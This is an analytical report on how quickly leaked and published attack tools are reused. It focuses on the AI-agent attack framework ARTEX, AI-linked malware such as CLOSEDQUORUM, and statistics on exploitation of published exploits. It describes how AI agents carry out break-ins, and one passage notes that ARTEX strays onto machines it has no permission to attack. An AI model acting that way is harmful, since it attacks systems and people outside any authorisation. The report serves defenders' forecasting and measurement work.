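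| BlueKeep exploit in Metasploit | None known | September 6, 2019 | October 23, 2019 | 47 days |
| Babuk, ESXi version | Babuk from January 2021 | September 2021 | April 2022 | About 7 months |
| LockBit 3.0 builder | LockBit 3.0 from June 2022 | September 21, 2022 | By September 26, 2022 | 5 days or less |

Attackers moved fastest when the leaked files took little work to turn into a working attack. LockBit's builder needed only a few settings, and many of the samples Kaspersky examined still used the defaults. Babuk's users had to compile the source code and often adapt it. The BlueKeep exploit was ready to run but unreliable, which may have delayed its use more than missing instructions would have.

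Fast reuse required vulnerable targets, but their presence didn't guarantee it. Nobody could patch Flash in the first days after the Hacking Team leak, and many owners of cameras and routers had no practical way to fix the weakness that Mirai used. EternalBlue's patch came out a month before the leak, but hundreds of thousands of computers still lacked it. BlueKeep also had plenty of targets, yet the lag before reuse was almost seven weeks.

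Leaked tools also tended to be reused faster when attackers already had a way to make money from them. Exploit kits, ransomware and coin miners were established businesses that could use a new way into other people's computers. Proofpoint found a version of Adylkuzz from 2014, so its operators probably only had to change how they delivered it. A leaked copy of PIPEDREAM would have been less attractive to these attackers because it was of little use for making money.

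Six cases can't show how much each of these conditions matters, especially since several of them often occur together.

### The leaks nobody remembers

These cases overstate how often attackers reuse leaked tools, since most of them are famous because somebody reused the tool and caused serious damage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 attack tools leak and criminals reuse 10 of them, each within a month. A study of only those 10 would correctly find that reuse happens quickly, but it would put the rate of reuse at 100% when the true rate is 10%. The lags in the table apply only to tools that attackers reuse, so they can't be used to estimate how likely reuse is.

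The Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools in the summer of 2016, but most people remember only one exploit, from the fifth release. BlueKeep helps correct for this focus on famous cases because researchers followed it closely before they knew how it would turn out. However, they chose it because it looked exceptionally dangerous, and attackers would probably be less interested in an ordinary published exploit.

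These lags may also not apply to tools found before use. Attackers had already used five of the six tools, or close relatives of them, before their release, so anyone who picked one up had good reason to expect it to work. The BlueKeep exploit had no such record, and neither does a prototype like PromptLock. To estimate how often attackers reuse untested code, researchers would have to follow every published exploit, including those nobody used, for the same length of time.

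## ARTEX, a published AI attack tool, and how it spread

Unlike most of the leaked tools, ARTEX had no known victims when its developer, who goes by Autumn-27, published it on GitHub in July 2026. The developer withdrew it on October 8. Its users left traces that anyone scanning the internet could count, so researchers can compare its spread before and after that date.

### What ARTEX does and who has used it

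ARTEX is an AI-driven tool for penetration testing, the authorised attacks that red teams carry out. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) explains its design. The operator chooses a target and an objective. One AI agent divides the objective into tasks, others carry them out with existing security tools, and all the agents share a record of their findings. ARTEX comes without a model, so operators connect their own.

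The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert published on November 13, dates malicious use of the tool to August or earlier. It highlights two campaigns. In one, thieves took personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) dates those breaches to between late September and early October.

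The other campaign went through ConnectWise, which sells software for managing companies' computers. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes it to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese government. According to the FBI, the compromise "enabled access to" more than 2,250 tenants (individual customers' areas of a cloud service). Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes Microsoft's researchers using a weaker word, saying that ARTEX let the group "reach" that many tenants, at 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*, reports that Microsoft said most of the group's targeting failed. But in several cases, the group went from first targeting an organisation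 to having privileged access in under three hours.

The FBI also warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks on many targets at once. There is better public evidence that ARTEX speeds up attacks than that it helps unskilled users. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six groups that have abused the tool, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, and describes them as accelerating their existing workflows. These groups could already break into companies. Novices may be using ARTEX too, but companies like Microsoft are much more likely to recognise a group they have followed for years.

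### Counting consoles from outside

Operators control ARTEX through a web console that they host on their own servers. Many leave the console open to the internet, although the software doesn't require it. Every version, including renamed copies and an English translation, shows the same small icon in the browser tab. The security company Intezer searched a commercial archive of internet scans for that icon and counted the addresses where it appeared between June 1 and November 24.

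The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that Intezer found 8,427 ARTEX consoles, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer took the code down. Fewer than 10 new consoles appeared each week in August, compared with between 900 and 1,300 a week after the withdrawal.

Other organisations got much lower numbers. Lake's *ARTEX* (2026) reports that Censys, which also scans the internet, had found 1,465 hosts by November 5. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes daily scans for 15 AI attack frameworks, which found about 4,200 exposed copies on November 23. ARTEX usually made up around 70% of the total, which would be roughly 2,900 copies that day.

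| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intezer | Every address that showed an ARTEX console at any time | June 1 to November 24 | 8,427 |
| Intezer | Addresses that showed one in the final week | Week to November 24 | About 4,200 |
| Censys | Hosts with an exposed copy | Reported November 5 | 1,465 |
| Shadowserver | Exposed copies on a single day | November 23 | About 2,900 |

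Most of the difference between these figures comes from the periods they cover. Intezer's total includes consoles that had long since disappeared, and half of all consoles stayed reachable for about eight days or less. By November 5, Intezer's running total would have been between 4,400 and 6,000, three to four times what Censys reported, but many of those consoles were already offline.

Shadowserver's daily figure is also consistent with Intezer's weekly count of about 4,200. If about 2,900 consoles were online at the start of a week and another 900 to 1,300 appeared during it, a scanner would find 3,800 to 4,200 over the week.

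The unit counted can matter as much as the period covered. Censys' *AdaptixC2* (2026), on a conventional command-and-control framework, counts 390 separate web services on 217 hosts, and either number would be accurate in a headline.

### What a console count measures

The count of 8,427 is the number of internet addresses that showed an open ARTEX console. It doesn't give the number of operators, because a console that moves to a new server is counted twice. The consoles were short-lived, so one person who rented a new server every week from October 8 to November 24 could account for seven of them. The count also misses consoles behind firewalls, and the FBI thinks the true number of deployments is probably much higher.

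A console also doesn't show that its owner is a criminal. Сизов (2026), in *Сотні хакерських ШІ інструментів Artex стали публічно доступними в інтернеті*, reported for a Ukrainian news site that Silas Cutler, a researcher at Censys, said authorised testers run many of them. Researchers run them too. Joensen (2026), in *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, describes running a copy against the website of his own security company to see whether the target could fight back.

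According to the same Ukrainian report, more than 800 of the copies Censys found required no password. A stranger could therefore use a legitimate tester's console to attack someone else, so knowing who owns a console wouldn't always show what people use it for.

Shadowserver has some evidence of hostile use. Between November 9 and 23, its honeypots received traffic from more than 80 addresses running AI attack frameworks, equal to about 2% of the copies it could see on one day. The share of hostile operators is probably higher, since a spy who picks targets carefully would never touch a honeypot, and attackers often route their traffic through other addresses. But some of the 80 may have been careless testers. Joensen found that ARTEX quickly started looking into companies that merely resembled its target, so an authorised test can stray onto machines it has no permission to attack.

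### Whether the withdrawal caused the growth

The Hacker News says Intezer's series shows "what the takedown actually did". The series does show that the withdrawal failed to stop ARTEX. For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were still handing out copies in late November. It is less clear whether the withdrawal made ARTEX spread faster, since the growth had begun before it.

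Intezer's totals imply that 831 consoles appeared before October 8. If new consoles were as rare in July as in August, about 750 of these appeared between the end of August and October 8, or about 140 a week. That is at least 14 times the August rate, at a time when the original code was still on GitHub.

Suppose the spread simply followed that trend, with 10 new consoles in the last week of August and the weekly number doubling after that. About 620 would have appeared in the five weeks to October 5 and 640 in the following week, which fits the total of 831 by October 8 quite well. The next week would have brought 1,280, with or without a withdrawal. The actual weekly number levelled off at 900 to 1,300, so the withdrawal may even have slowed the spread, although adoption usually levels off at some point anyway. A sudden jump in early October would fit the same totals and make publicity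 a more likely cause.

The publicity and the withdrawal are hard to separate because they came a day apart. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) came out on October 7. The next day, the developer removed the code, saying that malicious use went against the tool's purpose, and someone put the English translation on GitHub.

The weekly number of new consoles stayed within the same range after Microsoft named Storm-0940 on October 21 and after the FBI issued its alert on November 13. This is weak evidence against news coverage as the main cause, since the FBI's alert would then probably have produced a visible jump.

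The original project had collected an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars, GitHub's version of bookmarks, in its first 10 weeks. The English translation had nearly 18,500 by November 24, and on November 20 people copied it about once every two minutes. But the translation can explain only about a fifth of the growth, because only 19% of the consoles whose language Intezer could read were in English, and 80% were in Chinese.

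Demand for this kind of tool was also rising generally. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) reports that by September the company had seen more advanced attackers starting to switch from typing prompts to using AI agents. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency said in November that the number of AI agents reachable over the internet had almost doubled since October, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). If the use of similar tools that were not withdrawn grew just as fast in October, the withdrawal can't have had much effect.

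CyberStrikeAI, a similar framework, is a second test of whether withdrawing a tool makes it spread faster. ThreatBook, the Chinese security company that bought it in September, removed it from GitHub at the end of November because attackers were abusing it. Shadowserver had counted around 500 exposed copies a few days earlier. That count should rise well above its previous trend in the following weeks if withdrawal speeds up the spread. If it stays flat, ARTEX's growth probably had other causes.

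### Uptake of earlier frameworks

Intezer found ARTEX to be by far the most widely deployed framework of its kind, although it was the newest. The easiest comparison is with PentAGI, an older framework with a similar web console. Cisco Talos reported more than 700 reachable copies on November 13. Shadowserver saw over 400 on November 17 and fewer than 200 within about a week. On these figures, ARTEX had between 4 and 15 times as many exposed consoles as PentAGI.

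That range is wide because the PentAGI numbers are unstable. Its count fell by more than half in a week, possibly because users took their consoles offline or because a change in the software made the scanner miss some copies. Shadowserver's count for another framework, PentestCode, tripled in a day, more likely because of one large deployment or a change in detection than a rush of new users. ARTEX's growth is more credible because it lasted for weeks and two organisations measured similar levels.

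Console counts work less well for HexStrike AI because it plugs into programs people already use, such as the coding assistant Claude Code, so its users may never put a console online. Shadowserver's list of 15 frameworks includes neither HexStrike AI nor Villager, another AI penetration-testing tool, so its results can't be used to estimate how many people use either one.

A tool's GitHub stars are a poor guide to how widely it will be deployed. In early October, CyberStrikeAI had over 7,400 stars, roughly four times as many as ARTEX. By late November, ARTEX had about six times as many exposed consoles as CyberStrikeAI.

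### How much warning the release gave

ARTEX was released in July, and its first known malicious use was in August. The FBI gives only the months, so the gap could have been as short as a few days and was at most two months. Talos says it was "within weeks". That is slower than the reuse of EternalBlue but much faster than the reuse of Babuk's ESXi version.

Anyone who waited for proof of misuse got no lead time. CrowdStrike's report came five to ten weeks after the first known malicious use, and by then thieves had broken into the South Korean institutions. The report also depended partly on luck, because the attacker had left a folder on the server open to the internet. The FBI's alert came more than five weeks after CrowdStrike's report.

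Counts of new ARTEX consoles would have helped only with the later attacks. Criminals were already using ARTEX in August, but fewer than 10 new consoles appeared each week, too few to suggest a problem. An analyst who checked the count regularly would probably have noticed it rising in September, perhaps early enough to warn banks before the breaches at the end of the month. But the count would not have shown that the new users were criminals or that South Korean banks were at risk.

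A release is also weak evidence that a particular tool will become widely used. Seven of the frameworks Shadowserver looks for had fewer than 100 exposed copies between them. Taken together, releases are much stronger evidence that criminals will use some of the tools. Italian and Swiss authorities have linked automated attacks to at least five agentic tools, including ARTEX, PentAGI and CyberStrikeAI. In July, a forecaster would have had good reason to expect criminals to use at least one published framework by the autumn, but much less reason to expect them to use ARTEX in particular.

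Some defenders could have acted on the broader forecast without knowing which framework attackers would choose. The FBI found that ARTEX works especially well against systems that get little attention, such as partner portals, old services and staff applications. A company could have started finding and fixing its own neglected systems in July, though it might have had only a few weeks to finish.

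## How many AI-linked malware samples reach a victim

Counts of ARTEX consoles show how far the tool spread, but not whom its users attacked. The security company Unit 42 has software on its customers' computers, so it could check how many of 405 AI-linked malware files had appeared there. Only 12 had, according to results it published on August 25, 2026. The company knew the other 393, or 97%, almost entirely from VirusTotal and from sandboxes, which are isolated systems for running suspicious files to see what they do.

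The study can't support the conclusion that about 3% of AI-built tools get used, because of how Unit 42 chose the files and where it looked for them.

### What Unit 42 counted

Unit 42 took its files from VirusTotal, published research and its parent company's own sandbox. It included malware if AI was part of how it worked, how it reached people or how its makers branded it. The collection included both ransomware that queries an AI model and ordinary coin miners with "ChatGPT" in the file name. Unit 42 doesn't say how many files of each kind it collected.

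| Malware seen on customers' machines | Files | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Researchers think a model wrote part of the code |
| Recipe Lister, a recipe app with a hidden backdoor | 1 | Posed as an AI application |
| Oyster backdoor, inside a fake Dropbox installer | 1 | Unit 42 links installers like this one to AI-written code |
| Rhadamanthys, which steals information | 1 | Arrived through a chain of programs that involved AI |
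| A fake component of a Chinese security product | 1 | Arrived alongside AI-branded bait |

The study's text mentions seven FunkSec files, but its sample list has eight, the number needed for the total of 12. FunkSec is the only one of the five whose main program is thought to have been written with a model's help. Nothing in Unit 42's descriptions suggests that any of the 12 files calls a model while it runs.

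Some files were in the collection because attackers had already used them. Unit 42 included the fake security component after seeing it in real campaigns, and earlier reporting had described the attack that delivered Rhadamanthys. Anyone forecasting what happens to tools found before use would have to exclude such files first.

The number of files is also a poor measure of the number of attacks. Recipe Lister was a single file, but it appeared at more than 50 organisations and set off more than 9,600 alerts. Unit 42 reports that its products blocked it on every protected machine, so even the 12 files that reached customers are evidence of attempted break-ins, not successful ones.

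### What the margin of error leaves out

Twelve out of 405 is 3.0%, with a 95% confidence interval (Wilson's method) of about 1.7% to 5.1%. The interval accounts for chance, assuming Unit 42 picked its files independently and at random from a much larger pool. It does not correct for an unrepresentative collection, and adding 4,000 files gathered the same way would narrow the interval without making the collection more representative.

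The files weren't independent either, since two-thirds of those seen on customers' machines were builds of FunkSec. If FunkSec's author had produced one build instead of eight, Unit 42 would have seen 5 files out of 398, or 1.3%, which is below the bottom of the interval. A share of malware families would be more useful than a share of files, but Unit 42 doesn't say how many families the whole collection contained, only that it found five on customers' machines.

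It is also unclear whether 3% is low. Kovacs (2026) took the study to show that, as the article's headline puts it, *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*. Showing this would require the same search for 405 ordinary malware files from the same sources, and Unit 42 reports no such comparison. Most ordinary malware in public archives may also never appear on the machines of one company's customers. If the share for ordinary malware is also about 3%, AI-linked files reach victims about as often as ordinary ones.

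### Attacks that the records would miss

Unit 42's endpoint records end in June 2025, a month before the first public report of an attack with an AI-driven tool. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Ukraine's computer emergency team first described LAMEHUG, the earliest known malware with AI built into it, in July 2025. Google calls the same program PROMPTSTEAL. Files created after June 2025 could not appear in Unit 42's records, so the data are censored. If half the files in the collection were created after that date, Unit 42 saw 12 of the roughly 200 files it could have seen, or 6%.

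The company searched by digital fingerprint, a value that changes completely if anyone alters a single character of the file. If an attacker rebuilt a tool before using it, the fingerprint would have changed and the search would have missed the tool.

Data from one company's customers is most likely to miss attacks with few victims. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company protects one organisation in ten. If attackers use a tool against five organisations chosen without regard to their security products, the company has a 59% chance of protecting none of them. If they use it against 50, the chance falls to about half a percent. Telemetry is therefore good at finding something like Recipe Lister but poor at finding a spy's custom program. *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) describes attackers who used such custom malware.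 These programs may also never reach VirusTotal, in which case they would be missing from the collection too.

Other attackers don't need new malware. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked campaigns in which AI agents broke into systems with standard tools. A count of AI-linked malware would leave out these attacks.

Two days after Unit 42's malware study came out, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power* (Kapko, 2026) reported the team's warning that early waves of attacks using AI agents had begun and that organisations were unprepared. The study and the warning can both be true, though they appear to conflict, because the study covered files and its records were more than a year old.

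All of these gaps would make 3% too low. Uploads by researchers would too, if the figure is meant to show what criminals do with their tools. If 300 of the 393 unseen files came from researchers and from companies testing their defences, then attackers got 12 of the remaining 105 files onto customers' machines, or 11%. The files that Unit 42 collected because of known attacks would make 3% too high. Nobody outside the company can work out the net effect without a list of where each file came from and when it first appeared.

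### A collection 55 times as large

Arctic Wolf's collection of 22,331 AI-marked files is 55 times the size of Unit 42's. The companies covered different periods and also searched for different things. Arctic Wolf's rules flagged files with signs of AI, such as tutorial-style comments or citation marks left over from a chatbot's web search. A company could make its count of "AI malware samples" several times larger or smaller by changing its rules, even if attackers did nothing differently.

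Arctic Wolf linked only 1.4% of its files, or about 310, to targeted attacks or to groups it already knew. This figure isn't comparable to Unit 42's 3% because it doesn't measure how many files reached a victim. It can include programs that a known group wrote but never used, and it can leave out programs that an unknown criminal used to infect thousands of people.

The two companies also disagree about who made the rest. Arctic Wolf attributes the overwhelming majority to unknown or less skilled attackers, whereas Unit 42 attributes its unseen files mostly to researchers and security testers. Both could be right, since their collections differ, but a file with no known author or victims is consistent with either explanation. Some of Arctic Wolf's files could not have hurt anybody because they crashed immediately when they tried to load a nonexistent component that the model had specified.

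### Unfinished malware before the AI era

Graziano, Canali and colleagues (2015), in *Needles in a Haystack*, searched specifically for malware under development. They had about 32 million files that people had submitted over six years to Anubis, a public sandbox. Authors sometimes submit a program, change it and submit it again, so the researchers looked for small groups of similar files that arrived close together. They first narrowed the collection down:

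1. They kept the 6 million files that came from regular users.
2. They removed files that belonged to large batches, which left 522,000.
3. They removed files that Symantec or VirusTotal already knew, which left 214,000.
4. They removed packed programs, whose code is compressed or disguised, which left 121,000.

The researchers compared files submitted within seven days of each other, which produced 5,972 groups averaging 4.5 files each. They then compared the structure of the code within each group and trained a classifier on 157 examples, 66 of which were development cases. The classifier used properties of the files and of how people had submitted them. It flagged 3,038 groups as possible development cases, of which 1,474 were malicious.

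In one case, somebody compiled three versions of a program within 15 minutes and submitted each less than a minute after compiling it. Hardly anyone except the author could have submitted them that quickly. The author was apparently testing ways to recognise the sandbox, so that the finished malware could behave harmlessly there. This timing is much better evidence of unfinished work than debugging logs, because it shows when the author was working.

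The malware went undetected for an average of 135 days. The study also reports thousands of infected computers in 13 countries, so at least some of the programs reached victims. A few programs could account for all the infections, so the total doesn't show what share of them did.

The researchers also found files in the sandbox from 12 well-known attack campaigns.

| Campaign | Months before public disclosure | Submitted from |
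|---|---|---|
| Regin | 44 | United Kingdom |
| APT1 | 43 | United States |
| Pitty Tiger | 42 | United States |
| Equation | 23 | United States |
| Beebus | 22 | Germany |
| NetTraveler | 14 | United States |
| Pacific PlugX | 12 | United States |
| Red October | 8 | Romania |
| BrutePOS | 5 | France |
| Operation Aurora | 4 | United States |
| LuckyCat | 3 | United States |
| Stuxnet | 1 | United States |

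The median time to disclosure is 13 months, but this is a poor measure of lead time. Disclosure is the date when a security company told the public about a campaign, and the attackers may have been at work for years by then. The abstract of the study, by Graziano and colleagues, describes some of these files as arriving months or years "before they were detected in the wild", which suggests they were found before use. Graziano later clarified on Cisco's blog that security companies usually detect such threats within hours, but that connecting the files to the right campaign took months or years.

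A victim or an investigator could also have submitted the files. The table therefore shows that an archive held useful evidence before anyone understood it, but not how long before an attack a tool becomes visible. To measure that, researchers would need the date of the first known victim, which in some of these campaigns may be earlier than the submission.

### Watching attackers write the code

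Requests to AI models can reveal malware even earlier than sandbox uploads do. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analysed prompt logs from attackers' machines, which ran coding assistants including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers had accidentally exposed the logs online. They had used the models to write malware and look for software flaws, and one had built a chatbot to cheat people out of cryptocurrency.

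Logs like these are better evidence of intent than a finished program, because people often tell an assistant what they want the code for. They also show when the work was done, although the attack may already be under way by then, as it apparently was when the Iranian group asked Gemini for help with its script.

Anthropic and OpenAI can see what a user asks their models to write, but they can't normally see what the user does with the code elsewhere. Closing the user's account may also prevent the attack they are trying to predict. Individual cases can therefore show that criminals use models to write malware, but not how much of it reaches a victim.

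AI companies could come closer to measuring the share of samples that reach a victim. A company could keep distinctive fragments of the malware code it found in closed accounts, search for them in public archives and incident reports after six months, and publish the numbers of cases and matches. This method would still miss users who rewrote the code, and it would cover only attackers the company had caught. But the company would count each case before anyone knew its outcome, which isn't true of Unit 42's collection.

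### CLOSEDQUORUM and the effect of searching harder

On September 22, 2026, Cisco Talos released CAIRN, a free toolkit for finding malware that uses AI. *Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) explains that the toolkit works without downloading or running the malware. CAIRN applies up to 24 filters to information about each file, such as extracted text or sandbox behaviour, to find traces like prompts and model providers' addresses.

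Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes attackers using a different tool that is also called Cairn, an open-source framework whose AI agents carry out break-ins. Anyone who counts threats by searching for names could easily confuse the two.

The first discovery Talos published from its CAIRN searches was CLOSEDQUORUM, an AI-driven Windows implant that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes how the implant queries up to four commercial models for its next action and follows the majority, so it can work without a human operator or a control server of its own. Talos had not confirmed that anyone had used it.

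CLOSEDQUORUM is more worrying than PromptLock because Talos linked its developer to posts about payment-card fraud on criminal forums. However, the public copy had placeholders instead of keys to the models, so it could not have queried them. One of its listed actions also had no code to carry it out, according to Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026).

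The developer's own test versions show that the keys are added when the program is built, so a working copy would have a different fingerprint from the public one. A company that searched its customers' machines for the public copy's fingerprint and found no match would therefore learn almost nothing about whether criminals use CLOSEDQUORUM.

Talos found the implant because it was looking for malware of this kind, and now anyone can run the same searches. Suppose, with invented numbers, that public archives hold 1,000 unused AI-driven tools and that attackers use 50 others each year. Researchers find 2% of the unused tools in the first year and 10% in the second, after a better search toolkit comes out. The number of finds rises from 20 to 100, even though criminals have not built more tools or increased their attacks. A forecaster who gave every find equal weight would raise the expected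 number of attacks for no reason.

Talos's other discoveries that autumn suggest that attacks may be rising as well. *NIK C2* (Raghuprasad, 2026) described a command-and-control framework with built-in AI that Talos had observed in the wild. Two days later, *Appraisal by AI* (Fetterman, 2026) described VOLTA, which steals passwords and uses a model to rank each victim's most valuable assets. Three reports in under six weeks could reflect more activity by attackers, more searching by Talos, or both.

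CAIRN could help to separate these explanations if researchers ran the same version of its filters on each month's new uploads and divided the matches by the total number of files uploaded. A rise in that share could not come from better filters. It could still come from researchers uploading more experiments, so somebody would need to check a random sample of the matches for victims. Attackers might also learn to hide the traces that the filters detect, and the share would then fall even if they were building more tools.

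## How often and how soon published exploits are used

Nobody has a list of every attack tool, so nobody can calculate what share of them attackers use. For software flaws, the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue is close to a complete list, and it gives each flaw a unique number whether or not anyone ever attacks it. Researchers can match those numbers to public exploit code and to attacks, so exploits provide the largest body of data on how often a capability leads to use.

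### Three rates that are easy to confuse

A flaw may have public exploit code, attackers may exploit it, or both. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021), which the security company Kenna commissioned, gives figures for all three. It covers 59,695 flaws published between 2017 and 2020. Of these, 6.5% had public exploit code, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. Out of every 1,000 flaws, that means:

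| | Attackers exploited it | No known attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public exploit code** | 13 | 52 | 65 |
| **No public exploit code** | 24 | 911 | 935 |
| **Total** | 37 | 963 | 1,000 |

Attackers exploited 20% of the flaws with public code (13 of 65) and less than 3% of the others. Public code was about 6.5 times as common among the attacked flaws (35%) as among the rest (5.4%), and this ratio is the likelihood ratio used in Bayes' rule. Even so, about two-thirds of the attacked flaws had no public exploit, so a defender who watched only for published code would have missed them.

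Cyentia counted flaws that had both public exploit code and recorded attacks, regardless of which came first, so the 20% is not quite the chance that an attack follows the release of an exploit. Researchers sometimes publish code because attackers are already using a flaw. Researchers and attackers also prefer widely used software, so some of these attacks would probably have happened without the public code.

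The rate also depends heavily on the data used. In an earlier collection of 94,077 flaws going back to 1999, 22.4% had public code but only 1.2% had both public code and a known attack. Attackers are therefore known to have exploited about 5% of the flaws with code, a quarter of the later figure. Cyentia's explanations for the differences between its two collections include a large expansion of the CVE programme, new sources of attack data, and old flaws that attackers had exploited long before, none of which is a change in how attackers treat published code.

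### When public exploits appear

Exploit code usually comes out quickly or not at all. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) found public exploits for about 4% of flaws over six years (3,164 of 75,807). This is lower than Cyentia's 6.5%, probably because the paper covered two public repositories and Cyentia used a wider range of sources.

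The median time to publication was two days, but the mean was 91 days. A few very late exploits can produce this gap. For example, if ten exploits appear after 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 20, 180 and 700 days, the median is two days and the mean is 91, almost entirely because of the last two. The median better describes a typical exploit, but the high mean reflects some that appeared months later.

Both figures leave out the 72,643 flaws that got no public exploit during the study. Since half of the exploits appeared within two days, a flaw without one by then had only about a 2% chance of getting one later. The type of flaw affected these chances a lot, while a higher severity score raised them only slightly.

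### Predicting attacks with EPSS

FIRST, an international association of security response teams, runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which uses data like these to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) described the original version, which estimated the chance of exploitation within a year of a flaw's disclosure. The current version covers the next 30 days, and FIRST updates the scores daily.

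The system's inputs include the software's vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its severity measures, online mentions and public exploit code, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025). *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) also lists threat intelligence feeds and the day of the week. More than 170 experts help develop the system, according to *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023).

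FIRST publishes its general method and results but not the data or the model, so outsiders can't recalculate how much weight the model gives exploit code. Cyentia's likelihood ratio of 6.5 is a reasonable guide to the effect of exploit code alone. The extra effect is probably smaller in a model that already includes the vendor and online mentions, because all three are related to how popular the software is.

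Researchers judge EPSS by its efficiency and coverage. Efficiency is the share of flaws chosen for fixing that attackers exploit, and coverage is the share of exploited flaws that were chosen for fixing. In Cyentia's data, fixing only the flaws with public exploit code would give an efficiency of 20% and a coverage of 35%. Fixing every flaw would raise coverage to 100% but lower efficiency to 3.7%. According to *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, EPSS does significantly better on both measures than the CVSS severity scale. Cyentia similarly found that attackers mostly ignore severity scores when they choose flaws.

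These measures test whether EPSS ranks flaws correctly, but not whether its probabilities are accurate. If FIRST doubled every score, the ranking would stay the same, and a company that fixed the top 5% of flaws would get identical results. But a forecaster who read a 10% score as a 10% chance of exploitation would be misled.

EPSS also scores flaws of any age, so many of the attacks it predicts may be on flaws that attackers already use. Predicting that those attacks will continue is easier than predicting when someone will first use a new capability, which is the question when a tool is found before use.

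### When exploit code comes out before the patch

Cyentia found that when someone published exploit code before a patch was available, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier relative to the patch, with a median of 90 days. The previous volume in the series put the average at 47 days, but it covered a shorter period. Cyentia warned readers not to focus on the exact number, because the gap widens the longer researchers observe the flaws.

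Cyentia Institute describes this on its website as exploitation starting 98 days earlier. But the chart behind that number tracks all detected attacks, and the first attack can come long before most of the others. In the attack data, which came from Kenna and the security company Fortinet, 17% of exploited flaws were under attack on the day defenders deployed a signature for detecting them, but that day accounted for less than 0.2% of all recorded activity.

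Cyentia considered whether early exploit code prompts defenders to patch or detect attacks sooner, and found the reverse. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws whose exploits came out first, compared with 53 days for the others, and detection signatures also arrived later. Cyentia concluded that early publication helps attackers, and wrote that it had ruled out every other explanation.

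This comparison probably doesn't show that attackers became faster. It measures time from the day of the patch, so a slow software maker can produce the same result. If one company releases its patch three months later than another, attacks on its software will appear three months earlier relative to the patch, even if attackers moved at the same speed. Attackers may also have been exploiting some of these flaws already, which could be how the exploit code became public.

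The evidence linking public code to the scale of attacks is stronger. Among exploited flaws, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, spread across six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run commands remotely, activity was nearly 30 times as high. The popularity of the affected software probably explains part of this too, but criminals do copy published code into their own tools, which makes large campaigns cheaper to run.

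### Exploitation in 2025 and 2026

Attackers are exploiting flaws sooner, according to recent data from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws. An article on longform.social reports from VulnCheck's data that attackers exploited nearly a third of 2025's 884 known exploited flaws on or before the day of disclosure, up from about a quarter in 2024. VulnCheck also publishes charts of the time between a flaw's disclosure and its known exploitation, including one for 2026 so far.

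VulnCheck's charts measure the days from a flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database to its addition to the company's own list of exploited flaws. The measured gap is too long if VulnCheck learns of an attack months afterwards, and too short if the database is slow to add a flaw that people already know about. The charts also include only exploited flaws, so like the famous leaks, they can show how quickly attacks happen but not how likely they are.

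Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. But the 141 flaws were only 0.23% of those disclosed in 2026.

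| Source | Flaws covered | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Cyentia Institute, earlier collection | Published 1999–2017 | 1.8% |
| Cyentia Institute, later collection | Published 2017–2020 | 3.7% |
| longform.social | Disclosed in 2025 | About 1% |
| Markovic, reporting Google's data | Disclosed January–August 2026 | 0.23% |

Each organisation sees different attacks and counts them differently, so the 16-fold gap between the highest and lowest of these rates doesn't mean flaws have become safer. For 2025 alone, VulnCheck's total is about seven times Google's. Google's rate for 2026 is also low because attackers had little time to use the newest flaws, and because the number of disclosures grew quickly.

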